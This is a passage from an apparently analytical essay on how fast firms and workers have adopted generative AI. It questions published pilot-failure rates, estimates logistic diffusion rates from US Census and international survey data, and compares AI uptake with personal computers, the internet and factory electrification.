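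Six months is also a short follow-up period. Firms with more than $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, so they could easily still be installing the system at a six-month check. Because the research ended in June 2025, no pilot that finished after December 2024 could have had a full six months of follow-up. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the six-month window may understate success for complex systems.

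The sample is also small. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organisations, it means two or three of them. Even if the organisations were a random sample, which they were not, three successes out of 52 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 percent.

The report's finding on personal use suggests that workers may be using AI even where official pilots fail. Only 40 percent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90 percent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. (A chart in the report labels the 90 percent as a share of employees, which would be a far stronger result.) One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she found its output better. The firm's purchase looks like a failure, even though she was still using AI for her work.

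Project NANDA also has an interest in the conclusion. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on tools that do not learn, recommend agents that do, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will help determine which suppliers succeed. That doesn't discredit the interviews, but it is a reason to apply strict definitions where the report's are loose.

### How the number of pilots changes the answer

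Confusing pilots with organisations can greatly change a result. Suppose each pilot has a 5 percent chance of success. If pilots succeed or fail independently, a firm that runs n of them has at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Pilots per firm | Firms with a success, if pilots are independent | If half of firms can never succeed | If a firm's pilots all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
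| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because pilots at one firm share the same data, staff and approval procedures. The third column assumes that half of all firms have no chance of success and that the others have a 10 percent chance per pilot, which keeps the average at 5 percent. The true figure is probably between those in the second and last columns. Even so, with a 95 percent failure rate per pilot, nearly half of firms could have at least one success if they run enough pilots.

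If each organisation ran ten independent pilots and only 5 percent of organisations had at least one success, the success rate per pilot would be about 0.5 percent.

AI pilots can also be a good investment even if most of them fail. Twenty tools at $50,000 each, the price the lawyer's firm paid, would cost $1 million. Some of the best performers in *The GenAI Divide* saved between $2 million and $10 million a year by replacing outsourced customer service and document processing. If just one of the twenty tools saved $2 million a year, it would cover the price of all twenty in six months, not counting staff time.

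Counting firms with at least one failure has the opposite bias. Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) reports that 78 percent of organisations had AI projects that failed or remained stuck in the pilot stage. If every firm ran seven projects, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, 79 percent of firms would have at least one that didn't succeed. Orgvue sells organisational planning software, so it benefits if executives think poor planning is ruining their AI projects.

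### Abandoned projects in S&P Global's surveys

S&P Global's figures have a clearer basis. Its research arm surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior staff in IT and other departments in North America and Europe for *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). On average, respondents reported that their organisation abandoned 46 percent of AI projects between proof of concept, an early test of whether an idea works, and production. The share of companies that abandoned most of their projects rose to 42 percent, from 17 percent a year earlier.

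These answers date from October and November 2024. CIO Dive wrongly described the increase as happening between 2024 and 2025, which matters because models improved considerably in between.

The jump from 17 to 42 percent also exaggerates the change at a typical company, because it counts companies with abandonment rates above 50 percent. Suppose abandonment rates across companies follow a bell curve. An average of 46 percent, with 42 percent of companies above the 50 percent line, implies a standard deviation of about 20 points. With the same spread a year earlier, 17 percent of companies above the line implies an average of about 31 percent. The average would then have risen by about half, while the share of companies above the line more than doubled.

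That would still be a deterioration, and S&P Global (2025) notes that abandonment had been falling before. Its analysts blame hurried projects. But over the same year, the share of AI-investing organisations that had put generative AI into use rose from 41 to 60 percent, 13 points more than organisations had forecast. Abandonment and adoption can both rise when companies start more projects. A company that starts ten projects and drops three ends up with seven, while one that starts twenty and drops nine ends up with eleven.

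The 2026 edition used a different measure. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 37 percent of AI initiatives from the previous 12 months were live and delivering value. Organisations had terminated another 26 percent (S&P Global, 2026). The remaining 37 percent had no final outcome yet, so these figures don't show that 63 percent failed or that failure fell from 46 to 26 percent. Among initiatives with an outcome, 41 percent (26 of 63) had been terminated, which is fairly close to the older figure.

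Respondents also expected only 46 percent of recent initiatives to earn back their cost within 12 months. Energy companies and utilities expected a lower share, 43 percent, to do so and had a higher termination rate, 34 percent. But a project can miss a one-year payback and still do what the company wanted. Few of the energy companies and utilities thought their AI initiatives had underperformed against their objectives, and 40 percent said projects had exceeded expectations for process efficiency and employee productivity.

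S&P Global sells research to both buyers and sellers in the market, so it has no obvious stake in a high failure rate. The chip maker AMD even distributed a reprint of an early version, *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025), whose title gives the good news equal prominence.

### Gartner's forecasts

In July 2024 the advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that organisations would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner's undated web page *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the actual figure at 50 percent or more "by the end of last year", presumably 2025.

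If that is right, the forecast came true, but it was a fairly easy one. "At least 30 percent" would have been correct at 31 percent or 95 percent, and within four months of the prediction S&P Global's respondents were already reporting an average of 46 percent for all AI projects. Gartner also assessed its own forecast. It mentions an analysis of hundreds of implementations but gives no sampling method or definition of a project, and the page offers advice on avoiding the failures it describes.

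Gartner (2025) has since predicted that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. The announcement cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll measured how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled or expected to cancel. Gartner also believes that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually do. Some cancelled projects may therefore involve relabelled chatbots, and those cancellations would be little evidence about agents.

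A 40 percent cancellation rate would not be unusual either, given how many AI projects companies already scrap. In the same announcement, Gartner still forecast that a third of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1 percent in 2024.

Cancellation can be a sign of good management. In a survey of 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue, Gartner (2026) defined high performers partly by their readiness to stop or reallocate underperforming projects. These high performers reported positive returns on 81 percent of their AI initiatives. Only 22 percent of all organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Gartner called this a lack of success, but an organisation that is still expanding its use of AI hasn't failed.

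### What chief executives report

Chief executives see their company's accounts, but they may know little about individual pilots. IBM surveyed 2,000 of them in early 2025. They estimated that 25 percent of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return on investment over the previous few years, and that 16 percent had scaled across the company.

The 25 percent includes only initiatives that delivered the return the company expected, so one that earned 10 percent when the company had hoped for 20 would count among the other 75 percent. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that returns had settled at about 7 percent as companies expanded their pilots, below the roughly 10 percent that capital typically costs. That return is disappointing, but well above zero. Braun (2025) reported in Fortune that 85 percent of the executives expected positive returns from scaled AI investments in efficiency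 and cost savings. IBM sells AI systems and consulting, so it benefits from the message that AI is profitable once a company does it properly.

PwC (2026) asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories about AI's effects on their whole companies. Thirty percent said AI had raised revenue in the previous 12 months, 26 percent said it had lowered costs, and 12 percent said it had done both. Therefore, 44 percent reported at least one of the two benefits (30 + 26 − 12) and 56 percent reported neither. Twenty-two percent said AI had raised costs.

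The 56 percent with neither benefit includes many companies that had barely started. No more than 22 percent of chief executives said they were applying AI to a large extent in any one area PwC listed. PwC advises companies to build "AI foundations" and deploy at enterprise scale, which is work it helps clients do.

PwC's 44 percent is fairly close to the 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with some contribution to operating profit, given how different the samples are. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that 95 percent of organisations get nothing, though they are self-reported, and executives may credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway. The results also depend heavily on whether any benefit counts or only a marked one. A study of chief executives covered in Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026)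 used a stricter measure, and only 10 percent said that AI was driving growth.

A survey's choice of respondents can change the result just as much. The data company Snowflake surveyed early adopters, and 93 percent called their generative AI initiatives mostly or very successful. Early adopters who still use the technology have mostly had good experiences with it, and Snowflake sells the data systems that such projects run on.

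In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 25 percent of respondents had moved at least 40 percent of their AI pilots into production. Even if the other respondents had moved none, the average across respondents would be at least 10 percent (0.25 × 0.40), twice the 5 percent implied by the popular version of the MIT claim. Reaching production is an easier standard than a marked effect on profit, but "95 percent of pilots fail" suggests to most readers that the pilots never reached production.

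### Failure before generative AI, and without AI

High failure rates predate ChatGPT's arrival in offices. When RAND, a non-profit research organisation, reported that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, it was citing other people's research, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear. People often attribute the finding to RAND itself. RAND's 2024 study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, is based on interviews with experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Such interviews can identify causes but cannot produce a failure rate.

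Most of those lessons came from earlier efforts to build machine-learning models, which require a firm to collect and clean its own data. Buying a chatbot subscription takes much less work. RAND also advised leaders to commit each product team to a problem for at least a year, twice the follow-up period in *The GenAI Divide*.

A failure rate suggests a problem specific to AI only if it exceeds the rate for comparable projects without AI. Ordinary IT projects do badly too. A commonly repeated figure is that 71 percent of sizeable IT projects fail at least partly. McKinsey found that about half of IT projects with initial budgets above $15 million went over budget. On average, large projects cost 45 percent more than planned and delivered 56 percent less value than predicted. A rule of thumb for organisational change programmes is that 70 percent fail at least partly.

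So large technology projects commonly miss their expected return, and IBM's 25 percent looks less alarming beside McKinsey's figures. If 80 percent of AI projects do fail, that is only nine points above a base rate of 71 percent, but double a base rate of 40 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on which base rate is used, and none of these is a good match for AI pilots. An IT project with a $15 million budget has already passed several rounds of approval, whereas companies run a proof of concept to find out cheaply whether to continue.

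A better comparison would follow AI and non-AI projects of similar size at the same firms, from the same stage and with the same definition of failure. The nearest substitute is S&P Global's series, in which abandonment rose 25 percentage points between late 2023 and late 2024 as generative AI spread. That rise is too large to be sampling error in samples of about 1,000. It suggests that early generative AI projects failed more often than the AI projects before them, though the haste that S&P Global's analysts describe could have caused this as easily as the technology.

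### Questions to ask about a failure rate

- Is the percentage a share of pilots, tools or organisations, and how many pilots did each organisation run?
- Does the denominator include organisations that never ran a pilot?
- Did "failure" mean cancellation, no measurable profit, or less profit than somebody had hoped for?
- How long did the researchers wait, and where did they put projects that were still under way?
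- Who answered, and could that person know about both the project and its financial results?
- When did the respondents answer, as opposed to when the figure appeared in the news?
- What share of similar projects without AI fails by the same definition?
- What does the publisher sell, and does it make money from alarm about AI projects or from confidence in them?

### What a failed pilot can show about friction

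A failed pilot shows that a firm was willing to try a tool and did not get the result it wanted. Published failure rates do not separate pilots stopped by deployment friction from those that failed because the tool was not good enough or the firm had no profitable use for it.

Failure rates can even fall as friction rises. A bank whose compliance department rejects every proposal runs no pilots, so it has no failed ones to report. *The GenAI Divide* reports that 40% of organisations looked into a task-specific tool but never tested it. Some may have met a similar obstacle, while others probably saw a poor demonstration and sensibly declined.

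The time that successful projects take is more informative than the failure rate. The top-performing mid-sized companies that Challapally and colleagues interviewed took an average of 90 days to get from pilot to full implementation, while large companies took nine months or longer. The tools had worked in both groups, so much of the difference may come from the organisations. The comparison is imperfect, since it sets the best mid-sized companies against large companies in general, and large companies may also install more complicated systems. But unlike the failure rate, it measures delay directly, so repeating it for later generations of AI would test Christiano's claim that the lag shrinks as systems improve.

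## Deciding whether uptake has been fast or slow

We need comparisons to judge whether it is fast or slow to install an AI tool in nine months, or for a quarter of American firms to be using AI almost four years after ChatGPT came out. Workers have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers. Firms have adopted AI at roughly the pace they predicted and at roughly the pace of firms abroad.

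### The diffusion curve

A new technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because few people have seen the technology at work, speeds up as users multiply, and slows again as non-users run out. The simplest version, the logistic curve, makes growth depend on both groups:

dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of firms that have adopted AI, and r is the logistic rate. Under this formula, the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every year, and r is the yearly change in their natural logarithm. If r is 0.5, the odds grow by 65 percent a year and double about every 17 months.

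The logistic rate is useful because simpler measures of growth contradict each other. The BTOS rate rose by about 3 percentage points a year under its original wording and about 8 under the wording of November 2025, which looks like acceleration. But its relative growth fell from about 62 percent a year to 49 percent. A logistic curve with a constant rate produces both patterns in its lower half.

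### The rate in the Census data

The next table gives the rate separately for each wording, so that the jump between wordings doesn't count as growth. The figures for the original wording come from Tabarrok, and the later ones from Kent Applied.

| | "Producing goods or services" | "Any of its business functions" |
|---|---|---|
| First rate | 3.7% (September 2023) | 17.3% (16 November 2025) |
| Last rate | about 10% (early October 2025) | 24.6% (4 October 2026) |
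| Log odds, first and last | −3.26 and −2.20 | −1.56 and −1.12 |
| Years between them | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| Logistic rate per year | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These results are less precise than they look. If "about 10 percent" was actually 9.5 or 10.5, the first rate would be 0.49 or 0.54. The 17.3 percent came from a panel with unusually few AI users, and averaging six releases at each end lowers the second rate to 0.48. All of these rates are still close to 0.5.

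At 0.5 a year, adoption takes almost nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent (2 × ln 9 / 0.5 = 8.8). The share of American firms using AI would rise from 24.6 percent in October 2026 to 50 percent by about the end of 2028 and 90 percent by the middle of 2033.

That projection assumes that the rate stays constant and that every firm eventually adopts AI, but some firms may never have a use for it. If adoption levels off at a ceiling K, the formula uses K − p in place of 1 − p, and the same data give different rates.

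| Ceiling | Rate, original wording | Rate, wording of November 2025 | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 8.7 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

With a lower ceiling, diffusion finishes sooner but reaches fewer firms. If only half of firms ever adopt AI, use would reach 45 percent, nine tenths of its final level, around the start of 2030. A 50 percent ceiling also makes adoption appear to have sped up after the rewording. But the two wordings may have different ceilings, since more firms can use AI somewhere in the business than can use it in production. With ceilings of 30 percent for production and 60 percent for any function, the growth rate would be about 0.6 in both periods, so adoption would not have sped up.

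### Whether better models have sped up adoption

AI models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet the share of firms using them rose at about the same logistic rate before and after the survey's rewording. The survey would have detected a large change in that rate. If the rate had doubled to 1.0 in November 2025, about 34 percent of firms would have reported using AI by October 2026, rather than 24.6 percent.

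Shorter periods show more movement. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) cites the Census figure of 5.4 percent in the next table. The rates for September 2024 and September 2025 are calculated from Allen, who reports a rise of 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, over that year. The last three rows use averages of six releases.

| Period | Firms using AI | Logistic rate per year |
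|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2024 | 3.7% to 5.4% | 0.9 |
| February to September 2024 | 5.4% to 5.7% | 0.1 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 0.6 |
| Winter 2025–26 to early spring 2026 | 17.9% to 18.9% | 0.3 |
| Early spring to early summer 2026 | 18.9% to 20.8% | 0.5 |
| Early summer to early autumn 2026 | 20.8% to 23.3% | 0.6 |

The rate rose at each step in 2026. The Bureau's change of sample in July could explain part of the last increase. It cannot explain the rate of about 0.6 in the two releases since then, which compare panels within the new sample, although those releases span the switch to "Super Intelligence". So adoption may have begun to accelerate. But the rate had already swung from 0.9 to 0.1 and back to 0.6 within two years, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 in less than a year is weak evidence of a lasting change.

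A constant rate could also hide faster adoption among similar firms. The firms with the most to gain probably adopted first, so those without AI in 2026 would on average have less use for it than those without it in 2023. For them to adopt at the same rate, the tools would have to be better or cheaper, and the tools did improve. We cannot separate the effect of better tools from the effect of the remaining firms having less use for AI by counting firms alone.

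Other measures might show an acceleration that a count of firms misses.

| Measure | Period | Change | Logistic rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with 250 or more employees (BTOS) | January to October 2026 | about 30% to 40.7% | 0.7 |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | September 2025 to September 2026 | 43.8% to 55.9% | 0.5 |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs (RPS) | November 2024 to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 0.4 |
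| The same | November 2025 to May 2026 | 40.7% to 45% | 0.35 |
| Workers using it every workday (RPS) | November 2024 to November 2025 | 9.1% to 12.0% | 0.3 |

Large firms are the best candidate for fast uptake. In 2026 they adopted AI faster than firms in general, but it is harder to show that they adopted it faster than they had before, because their earlier rate is uncertain. Willison's chart shows every size group between 3 and 5 percent in late 2023 and the largest firms at 12 or 13 percent by September 2025, which implies a rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

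Daily use shows no acceleration. Allen describes it as growing at a similar pace to use at any frequency, and their relative growth rates are almost identical, though daily use grew more slowly in log odds. The worker survey as a whole also shows a slightly lower rate in early 2026 than in the previous year.

Paid AI adoption among Ramp's customers has grown at the same rate as adoption in the Census survey, 0.5 a year, but from a much higher starting level. The St. Louis Fed describes Ramp's overall series as rising steadily after a jump in the months following ChatGPT's launch. Individual suppliers' shares of customers changed much less steadily. OpenAI's levelled off late in 2025, while Anthropic's rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook it. A supplier can grow because firms switch to it or pay for it alongside another product, so its growth is poor evidence that more firms are adopting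 AI.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $1.7 billion on generative AI in 2023, $11.5 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. Spending grew almost sevenfold and then about threefold. Even the smaller increase far exceeds the 68 percent growth in the share of firms using AI. Better models seem to have had more effect on how much existing customers buy than on how quickly other firms become customers.

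### Workers and the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming copied their main question on AI from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey that began asking about computers in 1984. That year, three years after the IBM PC's release, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their jobs. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer. The published version has higher estimates for late 2024 and concludes that AI spread faster than the personal computer at work.

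Later data support the stronger claim. By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Current Population Survey, the share of workers using computers first exceeded 45 percent in 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC's release. Generative AI use at work grew at a logistic rate of about 0.3 a year from August 2024 to May 2026, compared with about 0.1 a year for computer use at work from 1984 to 1993.

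The starting date can change such comparisons, but the one used here probably makes computer adoption look faster. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower relative to AI. The 1984 question also covered any computer, so a clerk at a mainframe terminal would have answered yes. Neither problem affects the finding that AI use grew about three times as fast as computer use between survey dates.

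A better objection is that a worker in 1984 could use a computer at the office only if the employer had bought one, while a worker in 2024 could open ChatGPT in a browser. The computer figures therefore reflect purchases by firms, which the AI figures may not. Outside work, where people paid for their own computers, the gap was much wider, with 34 percent using AI after two years and 5 percent using computers after three. Bick and colleagues point to AI's low cost, and note that equal adoption at work need not mean equal benefits. They also quote Aaron Levie, founder of the online storage company Box, who recalled employees in the early 2010s opening Box accounts on their own and then bringing Box into their companies. Because workers can start using AI without their employer buying it, their fast uptake is weaker evidence about deployment friction in firms.

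The internet is a closer match on cost, though an American in the 1990s still had to buy a modem and a subscription. Two years after the public could buy access, 20 percent of the population used the internet, and after seven years 60 percent did, a logistic growth rate of nearly 0.4 per year. Use of generative AI among adults under 65, at work or elsewhere, has grown at a similar rate since August 2024. AI looks faster mainly because its use was already high soon after launch.

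Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* suggests much faster uptake. It reports that weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10 percent of the US population just under two years after launch and 30 percent about six months later, which would be a logistic rate of about 2.7. The 10 percent figure is doubtful, because in the RPS 19 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT in the previous week in the second half of 2024. The RPS leaves out children and retired people, who may use ChatGPT less, but this is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

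None of these comparisons is about firms. There seems to be no early count of American firms with personal computers that is comparable to the BTOS, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI uptake has been slow because 10 percent of firms used AI in 2025 while 25 percent of workers used computers in 1984.

### Factories and electric motors

In 1990, the economist Paul David compared the slow spread of electric power in factories with that of computers, and electrification has since become the standard example of a technology that took decades to matter. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) dates the first electric motors in American manufacturing to about 1883. In 1899, motors still provided under 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery, while steam engines provided around 80 percent. Motors overtook steam by 1920 and reached 78 percent in 1929. Their share grew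 at a logistic rate of about 0.14 a year from 1899 to 1929, less than a third of the current rate for AI use among firms.

However, the two rates measure different things. A factory with one small motor and a large steam engine would count as a full adopter in a survey like the BTOS, but would add little to electricity's share of horsepower. For AI, the closest equivalent to horsepower is the share of work done with it. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted between 1 and 5 percent of American work hours in late 2024. After two years, AI had therefore reached a share that took motors about 16 years.

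Even that comparison is too favorable to AI, because a motor did all the work of turning a machine, while an hour "assisted" by AI is still an hour of human work. But electricity's share of horsepower also exaggerated how much factories had changed. The earliest motors usually just replaced the steam engine and turned the same overhead shafts and belts. Manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. Anyone who judged electricity by its effect on productivity would have thought it slow for more than three decades.

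### Where AI adoption stood before ChatGPT

Some firms already used AI before 2022. In the Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, under 6 percent of firms used at least one of five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition. Weighted by employment, the share was about 18 percent. By the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent weighted by employment.

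At face value, the log odds of the firm-weighted rate rose by about 0.15 a year over those eight years, and those of the employment-weighted rate by about 0.1. Both growth estimates are probably too high, because the 2018 survey, like the BTOS before its rewording, was about producing goods or services. Measured from 2018, AI's diffusion therefore looks about as slow as electrification.

The long average combines two very different periods. The BTOS began in September 2023 at 3.7 percent, below the 2018 figure. The surveys differ in wording, so AI use may not have fallen, but nothing suggests it rose much in those five years. Cheap, general-purpose chatbots seem to have ended a long plateau. They also brought AI to more small firms. The employment-weighted rate was more than three times the firm-weighted rate in 2018, but less than twice as high by the winter of 2025–26. Many small firms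 started with a chatbot, whereas large firms already used earlier forms of AI that required data and specialists.

### What firms expected

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' BTOS answers about their expected use of AI with actual use six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The bureau's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, with large differences between industries.

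TechInformed gives two examples from the paper. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

The example from 2023 is hard to reconcile with the national rates, which rose by 46 percent between September 2023 and February 2024, though Highfill and Samuels may average the data differently. Adoption fell short of firms' plans more clearly after that. In February 2024, those plans implied that about 6.6 percent of firms would use AI by early autumn, but the rate in September was about 5.7 percent.

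Even the recent match between expected and actual adoption depends on which figures one uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. The average rate from May to July was 20.8 percent, so by that measure adoption fell about a percentage point short.

An average error of 2 points is also not very impressive, because AI use rose by about 1.5 points every six months under the original wording, so always predicting no change would have done about as well. The "faster than expected" period may also be partly artificial, if it compares firms' plans under the narrow wording with their reported use under the broad one. Allen found that adoption in June 2025, before the rewording, was in line with the roughly 9 percent that firms had planned at the start of that year.

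Firms' plans already include the friction they expect. A hospital that knows its security review takes a year will not predict using AI in six months. If its forecast is right, adoption meets expectations even though friction has delayed it. Comparing adoption with expectations can show whether obstacles surprised firms, and by 2025 they mostly hadn't. In professional services and finance, firms surveyed in late 2025 underestimated how much AI use would grow by the following spring.

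Highfill and Samuels also examined whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. They compared the reasons firms gave for using it between 2016 and 2018 with each industry's later production data. Industries where more firms wanted to expand their goods or services had faster productivity growth. Where firms wanted to automate labour, the use of capital rose, but labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. So few firms had adopted AI in those years that industry totals could easily hide real effects, and Highfill and Samuels treat the links as uncertain.

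### Other countries

Statistical offices abroad also survey firms about AI, but their definitions differ too much for a simple ranking of countries by adoption level. Logistic rates are easier to compare, since each country's definition stays roughly the same from one survey to the next. The table uses figures from Eurostat (the European Union's statistical office), the ONS and Statistics Canada.

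| Place | Firms covered | What counts as use | Rate | Logistic rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ten or more employees | Any of a list of named AI technologies | 13.5% (2024) to 20.0% (2025) | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | Registered businesses in most industries | Current use of some form of AI | 9% (September 2023) to 23% (September 2025) | 0.55 |
| Canada | Businesses with employees | Producing goods or delivering services in the past 12 months | 6.1% (spring 2024) to 12.2% (spring 2025) | 0.8 |
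| United States | Businesses with employees | Producing goods or services in the past two weeks | 3.7% (September 2023) to about 10% (October 2025) | 0.5 |

American firms were not clearly ahead in any of these comparisons. Canada's 12.2 percent is the closest match to the American production rate of 9.2 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and the longer Canadian reporting period could explain the difference. The European survey leaves out the smallest firms and prompts respondents with a list, and both choices tend to raise the reported rate. The share of American firms using AI in any business function was 17 or 18 percent in late 2025, so European firms could be slightly ahead or some way behind.

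The Canadian rate of 0.8 comes from a single year, and single-year rates in the American data could be well above or below the average. Friesen (2026), in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, reports that in Statistics Canada's last survey of business conditions, planned use of AI had more than doubled since 2024, but 52.7 percent of businesses still had no plans to use it.

Worker surveys support the differences that Eurostat finds within Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' reported use of AI in a 2024 survey with firms' adoption rates across 303 combinations of industry and country, and found a correlation of 0.86. The two kinds of survey therefore largely agree on where AI use is high or low, though they could still disagree about how high it is.

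In 2025 the share of firms using AI ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to about 5 percent in Romania, although both countries apply the same EU law on data protection and AI. Those laws alone therefore cannot explain a low national rate. Adoption has moved at a similar pace in America, Britain and the EU as a whole, so features unique to American institutions are unlikely to set the pace in America. Friction may still slow adoption in all these places, because firms in each have old software to connect, staff to train and purchases to approve.

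## Telling friction apart from missing capability and lack of need

A dental practice, a law firm and a roofing contractor may all report that they don't use AI. The dental practice wants a scheduling tool that would save it money, but its old records system can't exchange data with the tool, which is deployment friction. The law firm tried a tool that missed too many clauses in contracts, so the obstacle is missing capability. The roofer has so little paperwork that no tool would be worth using, which is lack of need. All three lower the adoption rate equally, but only the dental practice is evidence for the friction forecast.

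The explanations differ in what they predict would raise use.

| Situation | Friction | Missing capability | Lack of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model arrives and the firm stays as it is | Little change at first | Use rises soon | No change |
| The firm or its regulator changes and the model stays as it is | Use rises | Little change | Little change |
| Firms doing similar work have the same model | Use varies with their procedures, data and software | Use is low at all of them | Use is low at all of them |
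| Some work needs many approvals and some needs few | Use lags where approvals are many, even if the AI is equally accurate at both | No lag if the AI is equally accurate at both | No lag if the work is equally valuable |

### The reasons firms give

In the BTOS supplement of winter 2025–26, firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months were asked why and could choose several reasons. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, gives the answers for that state. They are probably a good guide to the country, because the NC Department of Commerce found that the state and the nation differed by no more than one percentage point on each of six measures of AI use and plans.

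| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms with no plans | Per 100 firms of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36 |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | about 22% | 12 |
| Privacy or security concerns | about 22% | 12 |
| Cost | about 7% | 4 |
| Lack of skilled workers | about 6% | 3 |

The last column is each share multiplied by 56.4 percent, the proportion of North Carolina firms that did not plan to use AI. Another 21.2 percent were unsure.

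National responses to the Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, were more lopsided. Of firms that did not expect to use AI, 80.9 percent said it was not applicable and 7.3 percent cited a lack of knowledge. About 71 percent of all firms did not expect to use AI, so roughly 57 percent of all firms considered it not applicable, compared with 36 percent in North Carolina two years later.

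Some of that fall comes from the change of wording. The first supplement was about using AI to produce goods or services, so a plumber could truthfully say that AI didn't apply to plumbing, even if he knew it could write his invoices. But more firms also cited specific obstacles in the later survey, as we would expect if owners who once dismissed AI had started to consider it and found reasons to hesitate.

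These answers come mostly from small businesses. In the winter of 2023–24, firms that neither used AI nor expected to had 18 employees on average, compared with 34 at firms that used it. A low percentage of firms citing cost or skills is therefore weak evidence about what delays a hospital or an insurer. The question also leaves out firms that already use AI, so the answers can't explain why a company with a chatbot in its marketing department hasn't adopted AI more widely.

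The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers barriers to wider use of AI as well as to first use. Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of UK businesses between January and April 2026 and completed 3,503 interviews. A simple random sample of that size has a 95 percent margin of error of at most 1.7 points. The researchers then interviewed 50 of the businesses in depth and prepared seven case studies of adopters, including a hotel, a coach company and a small arts organisation.

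Many businesses already saw AI as irrelevant in the first wave of that research, in 2025. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16 percent of businesses used AI, 80 percent neither used it nor planned to, and 51 percent viewed it as irrelevant to their operations.

In a separate ONS survey, 41 percent of businesses reported no barriers to adopting AI, according to The Next Web (2026). It adds that many of these businesses already use AI in a shallow way. But the ONS put AI use at 23 percent of businesses in September 2025. Even if all of those users reported no barriers, another 18 percent of businesses would have reported no barriers while not using AI. Adoption has probably grown since, which would shrink this group somewhat. Lack of need is the natural explanation for these firms, unless they haven't thought about AI enough to run into a barrier.

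### What "not applicable" can mean

An owner who calls AI "not applicable" may have examined the available tools and correctly concluded that none would be profitable to use, or may not know that AI can turn a recorded site visit into a written quotation. The form lists "lack of knowledge" as a separate answer, but owners can choose it only if they realise they lack knowledge.

Ignorance of this kind counts as deployment friction because it delays the use of a tool that would be profitable. If many of the 36 firms in 100 are in this position, the survey greatly understates friction.

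The share of owners who say they lack knowledge varies widely between surveys. ICIC, an American non-profit that studies inner-city economies, found that almost three quarters of small business owners who did not use AI said a lack of knowledge of new digital tools was holding them back. That is more than three times the North Carolina share. The samples differ, and "new digital tools" covers more than AI, but such a large gap suggests that some owners would choose either answer depending on how they are asked.

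"Not applicable" was also the most common reason for not using AI in an earlier Census survey covering 2016 to 2018. It was still the most common reason in the winter of 2025–26, even though AI had changed enormously in between. If owners were carefully comparing AI's abilities with their own work, the share giving this answer should have fallen more than it has.

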